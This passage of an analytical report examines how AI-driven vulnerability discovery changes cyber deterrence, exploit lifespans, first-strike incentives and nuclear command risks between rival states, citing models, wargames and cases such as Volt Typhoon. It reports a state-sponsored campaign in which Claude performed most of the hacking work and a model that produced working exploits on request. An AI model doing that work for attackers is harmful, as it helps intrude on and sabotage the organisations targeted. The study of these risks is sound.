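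where *T* is again the threshold and *V* the exploit's value at the start of a year.

| | Persistence 0.9 | Persistence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes above which the state uses the exploit | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Share of years in which it uses it | 53% | 83% |
| Value at the start of a year | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Value of saving it for later years | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The exploit remains nearly as valuable to a state that is willing to use it, but its value in reserve falls by more than half. Deterrence depends on that reserve value, because a state makes threats with exploits it has not yet used. Even if holding the exploit back also discouraged attacks, and this was worth 0.1 a year to the state, the threshold would now be only 0.28, compared with 0.64 in the earlier example.

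AI may also help victims notice an attack and patch the vulnerability, which gives the state holding the exploit a reason to wait. This effect is smaller, since the threshold would rise only from 0.17 to 0.24 even if using the exploit always destroyed it. These figures don't show that a state would sabotage a nuclear-armed rival over minor stakes, because the model leaves out retaliation. The state would have to subtract the harm it expects retaliation to cause from the stakes.

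A persistence of 0.5 is also an assumption, and current repair rates do not support it for all software. To reach it, defenders would have to find and fix about 44% of the flaws that would otherwise survive the year. If AI found 80% of those flaws but maintainers fixed only 12% of the ones it found, the rate so far for flaws Anthropic has reported, persistence would fall only to 0.81 and the threshold to 0.38. An agency with exploits for Firefox has probably lost far more of them than an agency with exploits for neglected factory equipment.

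The effect on each state's exploits also depends on who searches for vulnerabilities. American companies are scanning the software that Americans use, and because much of the world uses it too, their patches deprive both the NSA and its rivals of exploits. These companies have little reason to scan systems that only China or Russia uses. American exploits for those systems will last until Chinese or Russian defenders search them with comparable AI, so the exploits that matter most for threatening China may be becoming obsolete more slowly than those Healey tried to count.

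### Losses matter less to a state that can replace them

A state that can quickly make new exploits can show one to a rival, lose it to a patch, and have another ready before it needs one. This eases the conflict between secrecy and credibility that Green and Long described.

Suppose, still with a persistence of 0.5, that a state without an exploit has a 50% chance of making one by the following year. If it keeps its present exploit secret, it has a 75% chance of being armed next year, because it may either keep this one or replace it. If it reveals the exploit and the rival patches the flaw, the chance is 50%. In this example, being armed at the start of a year is worth about 0.55 more than being unarmed, so revealing the exploit costs

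0.9 × (0.75 − 0.50) × 0.55 ≈ 0.12

Without replacement, a state would lose 0.28 by demonstrating an exploit, compared with 0.60 in the original example. States therefore give up much less with each demonstration. A state can also demonstrate its skill with an exploit that it expects to lose soon anyway.

But the state also gives up less by using an exploit. If it attacks, its chance of being armed next year is 60% instead of 75%, so the threshold for use falls to about 0.07. Finding vulnerabilities in bulk makes the state's threats easier to believe but also removes much of its reason for restraint.

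Demonstrating an exploit may make more of a state's other exploits useless than the model assumes, because a rival with good AI could search all its software for similar flaws and fix many at once. Most public evidence of AI producing results in bulk concerns vulnerabilities. There is far less evidence for access, payloads or knowledge of a particular target, which a weapon still needs.

### What to count instead of a stock

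The number of exploits a state has stored is a less useful measure of its strength when each one lasts a short time and the state can soon make another. A state that adds 10 exploits a year, each lasting 6.9 years on average, would settle at a stock of 69. One that adds 200 a year, each lasting three months, would settle at 50, so the first state looks stronger. If both lost everything, the first would need almost five years to recover half its stock, while the second would need about nine weeks.

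Four things determine how quickly a state can make working exploits and how long they last. Outsiders can partly observe each of them.

| What to count | Why it matters | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of discovery | Limits how fast a state can replace its losses | Companies' published finds, but very few of a state's |
| Computing power and access to models | Limits how much software a state can search | Large data centres and public models, but not secret models or how much computing power goes to hacking |
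| Time to a working exploit | Determines how long a state remains unarmed after a loss | How soon attackers exploit newly published flaws |
| The target's patching speed | Determines how long each exploit works | Outdated software on public-facing systems, but little about isolated networks |

Published finds may overstate how severe the flaws are. According to an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its finds as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Public exploit code is no more reliable as a measure, because fake examples written by AI are now common for well-known flaws, as Peterson (2026) found when reviewing thousands of them in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*. Computing power is easier to estimate but is a weaker sign of intent, since the same chips can train a chatbot or search an enemy's software for flaws.

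There is better public evidence on how long it takes to build an exploit. In February 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its publication, and five more groups had joined them within a week, according to The Record. An AI agent had found the flaw, though Google does not say whether the attackers used AI. The case shows how fast attackers can work from a published description. Outsiders can't tell how fast a state exploits a secret flaw until defenders catch the exploit, and perhaps not even then.

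Comparisons between states leave out patching speed more often than any other factor, though it can matter just as much. Suppose a state makes two working exploits a week for the software a laboratory uses. If the defenders take 90 days to find and fix each flaw, about 26 exploits will work at any one time. If they take three days, the state will usually have one or none. A government can therefore reduce a rival's capability by speeding up patching, even if it knows nothing about the rival's arsenal.

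Production is still hard to prove, but a method that Anthropic uses could help. For each vulnerability it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. A government could do the same for its secret exploits and later publish the details of those that had stopped working, which would provide evidence of its production without revealing a working exploit. If it published 200 hashes in January and the details behind 60 of them in December, rivals would know that it had held at least 60 real vulnerabilities. If they believed that half of such exploits expire in a year, they could estimate that it had started with about 120. The remaining hashes might be fake, and the published details would embarrass the government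 by showing whose software it had left exposed.

### Attack and defence in the long run

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, has long argued that automatic searches for flaws will eventually favour the defender. A software maker can search its own code before release and remove a flaw for every user at once, leaving attackers fewer to find. Mozilla's experience supports this view. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271 flaws, according to SecurityWeek, so at least in this case AI did not uncover a kind of weakness that humans could not understand. Anthropic also expects AI to help programmers write new software with far fewer bugs.

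AI may greatly reduce the number of flaws without eliminating them. Suppose a product gains 100 flaws a year and its maker removes 20% of the existing ones each year. The total settles at about 500. If AI raises the share removed to 80%, the total settles at 125. If AI also lets programmers write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, the total settles at 250. The remaining flaws would probably be the hardest to find, which would favour the few states with the best AI.

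Others stress that a patch protects nobody until people install it. The credit-rating company Moody's reported in October 2026 that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Attackers needed four days in the BeyondTrust case. Publishing a patch can even help attackers at first, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Google suspects that they increasingly use AI to do this. Power stations and factories often patch even more slowly, because an update may require stopping machinery and some of their equipment no longer has a maker to support it.

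In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and 126 other organisations warned in an open letter that current defences would not hold much longer against AI-driven attacks (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA estiment que les cyberdéfenses actuelles ne tiendront bientôt*). Some signatories sell AI models or protection against attacks, but their warning is consistent with the repair figures.

The two views mostly concern different systems. Schneier is probably right about browsers, operating systems and other products whose makers have money, good engineers and automatic updates. The pessimists will probably be right about old industrial equipment for many years. An AI project relies on both kinds of system. A wealthy laboratory can use AI to secure its own code and patch it within days, but it may buy electricity from a company that cannot do the same. Saboteurs would then find it harder to corrupt a training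 run in secret and comparatively easier to cut the power, though a project usually repairs a power failure sooner than other damage.

### The transition

Defenders may win eventually but still be at a disadvantage for several years first. Anthropic says that defending the world's software might take years, while it expects AI to advance substantially within months. During those years, agencies will hold exploits for flaws that AI is about to expose.

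In the timing model, an agency has no reason to wait if such an exploit's chance of surviving the next year unused falls to 20%, the same as its chance of surviving use. Any net gain then justifies using it. An agency might reach that point when it learns that the maker of the affected product is about to scan it with a powerful AI model. The agency still has a reason to wait if it expects only one such scan, after which a surviving exploit would last as long as before. If the exploit has a 50% chance of surviving the scan, the threshold for using it is about 0.20.

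The temptation is greatest for a state whose AI is behind. Other countries' models are causing its old exploits to expire, and it cannot replace them as quickly as its rivals can. A state with the best models can let its old exploits expire because it can find new ones faster.

However, sabotage is seldom the best use of an expiring exploit. Disrupting a rival's laboratory achieves little if the rival is not close to a breakthrough, and it invites retaliation. Spying is useful at almost any time. An agency can also use the exploit for pre-positioning, which means planting hidden access for a possible later attack. That access may survive after the maker has patched the flaw, but planting it adds to the intrusions that a victim may mistake for the start of an attack.

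The agency can instead tell the maker about the flaw. In the example, a state that does so gives up a reserve worth 0.28 instead of 0.60 and protects users in its own country. AI therefore strengthens the case for disclosure under the American equities process, at least for software that both sides use and makers can patch.

There is little public evidence so far that agencies are rushing to use their old zero-days. Google attributed the rise in exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 to rapid use of high-risk exploits, rather than "a flood of new zero-days". That is evidence against a rush of noisy attacks, but much weaker evidence against quiet spying or pre-positioning, which defenders may not discover for years.

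## Does mutual vulnerability make war less likely or more likely?

Two states that can badly damage each other's networks may treat each other more carefully, or each may be tempted to attack before the other does. Which happens depends less on the total damage they could do than on how much a state gains by striking first.

Suppose a state in a crisis would lose 100 if its rival attacked first, 60 if it attacked first itself, and nothing if neither attacked. Striking first is better only if the state thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to attack. If a cyberattack could cripple the rival's forces enough to reduce the state's loss from striking first to 30, the threshold falls to 30%. If the rival could still hit back almost as hard, so that the state would lose 95 by striking first, the threshold rises to 95%. War is bad for the state in all three cases, but moderate suspicion would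 push it to attack only in the second.

### Why cyber conflict has stayed short of war

Healey and Jervis (2020) observe in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that no state had answered another's cyberattack with armed force. They usually side with the pessimists on cyber conflict, but they accept that in fairly peaceful times such conflict works as a pressure release because it lets leaders respond without killing anyone.

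Their clearest example is from June 2019, when Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond with violence.

Other research also suggests that cyber operations tend not to escalate conflicts. A statistical study by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness found that rivals mostly respond only to minor cyber incidents, and respond in kind. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber weapons are poor tools for escalation because a state may not have one ready when a crisis begins, and using one reveals the flaw it depends on. According to the Atlantic Council, experts used to assume that cyber operations were dangerously escalatory, but work of this kind has begun to change their minds.

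Economic ties also restrain states. When two countries trade heavily and use the same software and suppliers, an attack on one also hurts the other, which lowers the attacker's gain. In an earlier example, the attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 from retaliation, so a 20% chance of retaliation was enough to deter it. If the attacker's own companies would also lose 4, the net gain is 6 and a 12% chance is enough. The attacker suffers this loss even if nobody finds out who did it. Russia's NotPetya attack of 2017, for example, also hit Russian companies.

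Trade protects an AI project from attack less well than it protects a bank or a port, because corrupting one laboratory's training run would hardly disturb the wider economy. A government that feared permanent domination would also probably accept some commercial losses to prevent it.

### When the pressure release fails

Nearly all the evidence for restraint comes from the period since 1991, when the major powers were not close to war with one another. Healey and Jervis therefore expect cyber conflict to stay safe only if the coming decades resemble the past few. They describe three ways it could become dangerous.

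Healey and Jervis argue that cyber conflict can itself start a crisis, because states compete ever more aggressively over systems essential to them. The central cyber force of the US military grew from 25 people in 1998 to about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Everything digital grew in those years, but Healey and Jervis argue that states also became bolder with the same techniques. In 2008, Chinese hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns and only collected information. In 2016, Russia stole emails in much the same way and published them.

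In the second case, a crisis over another issue, such as territory, makes states willing to use cyberattacks they would normally consider too provocative. A victim that already fears war is also less likely to treat such an attack as a harmless way of releasing tension.

In the third case, which Healey and Jervis call the escalation inversion, war seems likely, and the qualities that made cyberattacks a safe option make them attractive as an opening move. They work best as a surprise, they seem less provocative than bombs, and an exploit may stop working if a state waits to use it. Jim Miller, formerly the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, believes that the incentives to begin a major conflict with attacks in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous".

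The strategist Lawrence Freedman doubts that such an attack would achieve much, because hackers cannot occupy territory and the victim could respond with conventional forces while it was still restoring power. This is a good objection to a surprise attack over a border dispute, but it is weaker in a close AI race, where delaying a rival by a few months might be all the attacker needs.

An AI race could combine the first and third cases. The laboratories would be both the object of the dispute and the targets, and each government might think it had little time left to act.

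### Forces that are both powerful and fragile

Networks make armed forces more capable but also give an enemy more to attack. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a report for the American think tank CNAS. One of her examples is the SA-3, an old Soviet air-defence missile. A digital upgrade raised its advertised chance of destroying a target from 50% to between 72% and 99%, but also connected it to networks that an attacker could enter. In 2007, Israeli aircraft flew into Syria without any reaction from its air defences, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut the defences down.

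Schneider argues that mutual vulnerability gives both sides a reason to strike first. The weaker state expects to lose unless it cripples its enemy's networks at the outset. The stronger state knows this, so it wants to destroy the weaker state's means of attack before they can be used. She compares dependence on networks with Japan's dependence on imported oil, which contributed to its decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 after an American embargo.

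By this reasoning, the most stable armed forces use networks but can fight without them. Schneider thought in 2016 that no military could be both highly capable and hard to hack. Her later work, summarised in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), focuses more on how a network is built. It draws on percolation theory, the mathematics of when a network breaks into disconnected pieces as parts fail. If every order passes through one hub and an attacker has a 20% chance of disabling it, the whole system has a 20% chance of failing. With three independent routes, each with the same 20% risk, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. But extra routes cost money, and a centralised network is more efficient.

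The paradox would also apply to armed forces that relied on AI running in a few large data centres. The AI might make them much stronger, but those few data centres would be an obvious first target for an enemy.

### Spies who might be saboteurs

A state that fears a surprise cyberattack can look for warning signs by breaking into its rival's networks. The rival may find the intruder and conclude that an attack is coming. Ben Buchanan describes this problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* and expects each side to respond with more secrecy and more intrusive spying, even if both want only to protect themselves. Healey and Jervis think the resulting spiral is easy to start and hard to reverse.

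According to Lawfare, Russia wants to disrupt Western countries, China wants to steal technology and threaten American infrastructure, and the United States does not want to give up its lead. All three consider cyber offence vital, so the spiral would continue even if each understood the others perfectly.

Finding an intruder is less alarming if the rival often spies even when it isn't planning to attack. Suppose a state believes there is a 20% chance that its rival is preparing to attack, and that a rival preparing to attack would certainly break into its command network. If a rival with no such plan would break in half the time, finding an intruder raises the estimate to 33%, which is enough to trigger a first strike in the opening example if the threshold is 30%. If a rival with no such plan would break in 90% of the time, the estimate rises only to 22%.

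Routine spying can be less dangerous than rare spying because the victim learns less from discovering it. The most dangerous discovery is an intruder in a system that rivals normally leave alone, especially a system that controls nuclear weapons.

### An advantage that nobody can mention

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain how a successful, undetected cyberattack on a nuclear command system could lead to war. Such a system includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the leaders who decide how to respond, the weapons crews, and the communications between them. Their argument starts from the idea that states are more likely to fight when they disagree about who would win. If both expected the same outcome, they could usually reach a settlement that reflected it and avoid the damage of war.

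Nuclear weapons make agreement easier because states can display them openly, as the Soviet Union did when it paraded its missiles through Red Square.

A hidden way into the rival's command system has the opposite effect. Suppose state A has secretly made state B unable to launch its missiles. If A reveals this to persuade B to back down, B can repair the system and A loses its advantage, so A keeps quiet. Given what each knows, both sides reasonably stand firm. A knows that it has little to fear, while B still believes that its missiles work and may take risks it would never take if it knew the truth.

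B might be safer if it discovered the problem. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that it might realise how weak it was and compromise, although many analysts fear that a state in this position would launch its missiles before it lost control of them. The table shows what Gartzke and Lindsay expect in each case.

| | B's command system is intact | A has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| B detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War is most likely |
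| B detects a compromise it cannot fix | A can gain concessions by bluffing, or B may launch early | A can gain concessions, or B may launch early |
| B detects a compromise and fixes it | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

The left-hand column includes false alarms, in which B believes that someone has broken in when nobody has.

The danger is greatest when one state is much better at hacking and the other is willing to take great risks, as with the United States and North Korea. Gartzke and Lindsay also worry about the United States and China. They consider the United States and Russia safer, because each has a large arsenal and a good chance of keeping intruders out.

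They describe the overall risk of nuclear war as minuscule and say that such cyberattacks would raise it slightly. In a later report, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay stresses how hard it would be to gain covert control of a nuclear command system remotely, so a cautious leader would not treat a hidden exploit as a guarantee.

A state that relies on stored exploits to punish sabotage can make the same mistake as B, because its rival may have secretly fixed the flaws those exploits use.

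### Chicken with a hidden weapon

Soper (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, expresses this argument mathematically. The model starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the nuclear version, each state either stands firm or backs down, and if both stand firm they launch their weapons. The payoffs below are illustrative, with state A's listed first.

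| | B stands firm | B backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **A stands firm** | −100, −100 | 10, −10 |
| **A backs down** | −10, 10 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The game of Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one state stands firm and the other backs down. In the third, each state chooses at random, with a 10% chance of standing firm, so there is a 1% chance that both stand firm and nuclear war results.

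Soper then gives each state some chance of disabling the other's weapons before launch. This changes the nature of the game once the chance exceeds

*p*\* = (*s* − *d*) / ((*s* − *d*) + (*w* − *c*))

where *w* is the payoff from winning, *c* from compromise, *s* from backing down alone and *d* from nuclear war. With the payoffs above, *p*\* is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. Below that level the game is still chicken. Above it, a state does better by standing firm whatever its rival does.

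If only A exceeds the threshold and B knows it, B backs down and there is no war. If both exceed it, both stand firm. They would often do better to compromise, but neither can gain by backing down alone.

Soper finds that these capabilities never raise the chance of a full nuclear exchange, in which both sides' attacks succeed. This finding excludes cases in which only one side's attack succeeds. The table includes those cases and uses the same payoffs. Its first two rows use the equilibrium in which both states randomize their choices.

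| Chance of disabling the rival's weapons | How often each stands firm | Both attacks succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% for each | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| 95% for each | Always | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 95% for A, none for B, and B knows | A always, B never | 0% | 0% |
| 95% for A, none for B, and B does not know | A always, B 10% | 0.5% | 10% |

The last row adds Gartzke and Lindsay's secrecy to the game by assuming that B behaves as it did before A gained its advantage. The chance that someone suffers a nuclear attack rises from 1% to 10%. If B had stood firm because it expected A to back down, a nuclear attack would be certain. The two rows for a one-sided advantage differ only in what B knows, so the danger there comes from the secrecy, not the exploit itself.

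Soper expects the threshold, *p*\*, to be close to 100% in a real nuclear crisis, because war would be much worse than backing down. Few cyberattacks are that reliable. But the threshold falls as winning becomes more valuable. If winning were worth 90 more than a compromise, as it might be in a race for dominance through AI, *p*\* would be 50%.

In another version of the game, a crisis gradually becomes more dangerous until one side gives in. A's resolve is the highest risk of disaster it would accept to avoid backing down. This is 18% with the original payoffs, but a 50% chance of disabling B's weapons raises it to 36%. B may be used to judging A's resolve from what is at stake, and would have no way of knowing that A would now accept twice the risk.

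### Testing the fear in a wargame

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people behave when they have such an exploit or know that a rival has one. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally powerful neighbour. Most players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years' professional experience.

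The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Both conditions applied to the third group, and neither applied to the fourth. Each team chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan. It then did the same for a second, more serious scenario, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

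No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The table shows the results of the second, which 97 teams played.

| Team's situation | Teams | Attacked the rival's nuclear command by cyber means | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 24 | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 23 | Had no exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 24 | Had no exploit | 0% |

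Over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. These results contradict the common fear that a vulnerable state would launch its weapons before it lost them. Having an exploit was more dangerous, because players were confident in it even though the briefing described it as no more certain than the vulnerability.

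The exploit also encouraged other kinds of attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyberattack and 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes. Only four planned to do so without a cyberattack.

Vulnerability did create a danger that develops more slowly. Some teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the decision, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate even if the only successful attack was on the command system. Such measures make accidental war more likely, although they also make a deliberate first strike less attractive.

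Judging by the percentages, about eight teams used nuclear weapons, all of them among the 50 that had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance of all eight being in that group would be about 0.4%. The difference between the two groups with exploits, about five teams against three, could easily be luck. The game is therefore good evidence that exploits embolden their owners, but not that owners who are also vulnerable are more careful in a serious crisis. There was some sign of such caution in the milder scenario, where teams that had an exploit and were also vulnerable used it about half as often as teams that had only the exploit.

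### What players can and cannot show

As in Tantalus, the wargame by Booth and Reddie, the comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. The researchers randomly chose which teams had an exploit, but they deliberately made it more powerful than any real one is likely to be.

Each team also made only one move per scenario, and nobody played its opponent. The game therefore tests half of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. It shows that a state with a secret advantage may become more aggressive, but not how an unsuspecting rival would respond. The vulnerable teams knew about the exploit because the researchers had told them. Their restraint is what Gartzke and Lindsay thought possible in a state that discovered its weakness.

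Tantalus had players face one another, but it is better suited to studying open warnings than secret advantages. Booth and Reddie conclude that cyber operations may be less escalatory than people first feared. They accept that players may not behave like real policymakers, but argue that for questions like these the alternative is often "no data at all".

In survey experiments, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. Respondents considered the destruction of a power plant less serious if hackers had caused it, and were much less willing to retaliate with force. Kreps and Schneider see this as a firebreak, a gap that helps stop cyber conflict from turning into war.

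Healey and Jervis draw a more worrying conclusion from the same result. If an enemy believes that Americans will tolerate a destructive cyberattack, it has more reason to try one. This is compatible with the first reading, which concerns what happens after an attack rather than whether one occurs. A survey of the public doesn't directly establish either reading, because a president in a crisis has advisers, secret intelligence and a reputation to protect.

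People also think harder in a game. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to players online and to survey respondents, 97.5% of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73% of the respondents.

### Would AI calm cyber conflict or inflame it?

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to make cyber conflict between states milder. Maschmeyer argues that AI is much better at the detection defenders rely on than at the deception attackers need. This gap should be widest where the stakes are highest, because large organisations have more data for their defensive AI to analyse and attacks on them require more cunning.

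One of Maschmeyer's examples is a 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign in which Anthropic's Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The campaign attacked about 30 targets but got into only a few. Claude also sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Maschmeyer concludes that AI made the hackers more efficient but not more effective, and that a group that needed to break into a particular target would probably have failed.

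His one exception is that as attacks become harder, a state may gamble on a single dramatic strike, which raises the risk of unintended escalation. For example, if an operation costs 5 to prepare and has a 50% chance of success, it is worthwhile for any prize above 10. If better defences cut the chance to 10%, the prize has to exceed 50. Most minor operations then stop, and the remaining ones have very valuable targets, such as a rival's most advanced AI project.

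Krishnan (2026) takes the opposite view in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* and predicts "chaotic asymmetry". An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all through slow procedures that AI cannot quickly reform. Krishnan worries most about criminals and amateurs. American strategy has assumed that the dangerous hackers work for states, which the United States can restrain by operating inside their networks. The threat of such operations does little against a small group that nobody can identify.

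Maschmeyer published his argument on 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the model undermines part of it. He wrote that AI struggles to produce original exploits. According to Krishnan, Mythos turned known vulnerabilities into working exploits 72.4% of the time, and engineers with no security training could ask it for an attack in the evening and have one by morning. Maschmeyer's prediction also depends on defenders patching the flaws they find, and so far they have fixed only a small share of those that AI has reported in open-source software.

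But an attacker also has to stay hidden in a network that the defender can watch, and there is less evidence that AI has made this easier. Krishnan's comparison, in which an attacker needs only one flaw but a defender must fix them all, leaves this out. Lohn includes both points in a list of nine advantages for attackers and nine for defenders, and finds that AI will strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

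Maschmeyer's prediction is therefore more plausible for a well-defended AI laboratory than for the power company that supplies it. If he is right about the laboratory, its rivals will attempt sabotage less often but may save it for when they are most afraid. Meanwhile, governments will face many more attacks by unknown hackers if Krishnan is right about everyone else, and they might mistake any of these attacks for the start of a rival's strike.

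### Which conditions matter most

Mutual vulnerability can work in either direction, depending on the conditions in the table.

| Condition | War is less likely if | War is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a first strike | The victim can still retaliate | The victim loses most of its ability to retaliate |
| Knowledge of weakness | Each side suspects that its own systems may fail | One side has an advantage the other knows nothing about |
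| Confidence in exploits | Leaders doubt that theirs will work | Leaders expect theirs to work |
| Life of exploits | They last, or the state can replace them | They are about to expire |
| Stakes | The loser can recover | The loser expects permanent domination |
| Economic ties | An attack would harm the attacker too | The attacker can confine the damage to its rival |

The first condition is the most important, because the others matter much less if both sides can certainly retaliate. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that new technologies may let a state paralyse its enemy's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, which would give both sides a reason to strike early. A government that wanted to threaten AI projects without creating this danger would have to keep its hackers out of nuclear command systems. It would also have to convince its rival that it had done so, and nobody has a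 reliable way to prove that no exploit is hidden there.

According to both the wargame and the theory, uncertainty about one's own strength is generally safer than confidence. This favours defences that leave attackers unsure whether an exploit will work, such as spare communication routes and frequent changes to a network. Officials who exaggerate the reliability of their own exploits may therefore be more dangerous than officials who exaggerate the reliability of the enemy's.

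An AI race between the United States and China would meet some of the conditions on each side of the table. Both countries have nuclear weapons that would be very hard to disable completely, and their economies depend on each other. But both might come to believe that the loser would never recover, and AI is shortening the life of many of their exploits. Neither of these last two conditions was present in the disputes behind the long record of restraint in cyberspace, so that record is weak evidence about how the two governments would behave if one seemed about to win.

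## What have rival states done with these capabilities, and what limits have they accepted?

China, Russia and the United States have all reportedly hidden code or access in a rival's civilian infrastructure, but there is no public sign that any has used it to do serious damage to the others. This could mean that deterrence works, or that none of them has yet had a good enough reason to attack.

A period without attacks proves little by itself about whether a threat deterred a rival. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a threat is equally likely to deter a rival or make no difference. If an undeterred rival would attack in only 2% of years, there is an 87% chance of seven years without an attack even when the threat does nothing, so seven such years raise the observer's confidence in the threat only from 50% to 54%. If an undeterred rival would attack in 30% of years, the same seven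 years raise that confidence to 92%. Judging whether a threat worked therefore requires some idea of how much the rival wanted to attack and what else was holding it back.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, American agencies and their allies warned about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. They gave a fuller account in February 2024 in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published by CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks. The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in Guam, a Pacific territory with large US military bases. It had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

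The agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing for sabotage. The choice of targets did not fit espionage. Once inside a network, the hackers explored it and then did very little, though they returned over several years to check that their access still worked. In one confirmed case, they had reached a control system and could have reached another.

A week before the 2024 warning, U.S. officials announced that they had removed some of this access by deleting malware from thousands of devices the group had hijacked to reach its targets (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

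China publicly denies such operations, but its officials reportedly came close to admitting Volt Typhoon in private. Schneier (2025), in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes a Wall Street Journal story about a secret meeting in December 2024, where Chinese officials linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as "a tacit admission and a warning to the U.S. about Taiwan". The meeting took place in Geneva and the Americans were from the outgoing Biden administration, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*.

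Preparation for war explains China's access more simply than deterrence does, since the United States did not know about it for years. *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (Statecraft & Strategy, 2026) describes how China's armed forces came to treat networks as central to defeating a "strong enemy", meaning the United States. Disrupting ports, power and communications could slow American forces on their way to Taiwan. Once the Americans had found the intruders, China could also use the discovery as a warning, with no further effort.

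Nobody can yet say whether the warning worked. It would be tested by a crisis over Taiwan in which an American president had to weigh helping the island against blackouts and water failures at home. China's restraint is just as hard to interpret. China may fear retaliation, but cutting off an American city's water in peacetime would also use up access that might be far more useful in a war.

### American code in Russia's grid

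In June 2019, the New York Times reported that the United States was stepping up its intrusions into Russia's power grid as a warning to President Putin (Sanger and Perlroth, 2019). According to Bloomberg's *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says*, the United States had been probing the grid since at least 2012. It was now planting code that could do damage. American agencies had warned for years that Russia had done the same to power plants, pipelines and water supplies in the United States.

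This time the threat was public, apparently with officials' help. Bershidsky (2019), in *Russia's Power Grid Is an Easy Target for U.S. Hacking*, found the officials' cooperation more interesting than the hacking and took the real message to be that the American military could attack Russia without asking the White House. Two officials had told the newspaper that they did not believe President Trump knew the details, according to Sullivan (2019), in *New York Times*, and Trump called the publication treasonous. Russian leaders therefore had to guess whether this was a deliberate warning, a leak, or the military acting on its own authority.

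They also had to guess what the United States wanted. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, could identify no policy change that would have satisfied Washington except Russia giving up cyber operations altogether. It compares the implants to a minefield, which Schelling used as an example of deterrence because the defender lays it and then waits. But a minefield works by marking ground that the enemy must not enter, and no American official had said publicly which actions Russia must not take.

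Russia has not blacked out an American city, either before or since 2019. The American nuclear arsenal and the lack of any obvious benefit to Russia would explain both periods. CERT-EU's *US & Russia mutually targeting their power grids* (2019), a memo from the European Union's cybersecurity team, cites a security company's finding that a Russian group was probing grids in the United States and Asia. The memo appeared five days after the newspaper story, so the probing had probably begun before the story and cannot show that the warning failed.

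The United States had condemned other countries for preparing attacks on civilian infrastructure, and the Internet Governance Project warned that if it did the same, the practice would seem normal. When Volt Typhoon came to light four years later, American officials had a weaker case for calling such preparations unacceptable.

### Nitro Zeus

The American plan against Iran, code-named Nitro Zeus, was larger and stayed secret while it was active. Mazetti and Sanger (2016), in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, describe it as a plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and fighting broke out. Thousands of people worked on it, spending tens of millions of dollars and planting code in Iranian networks that could be used for spying or, on the president's order, for attack.

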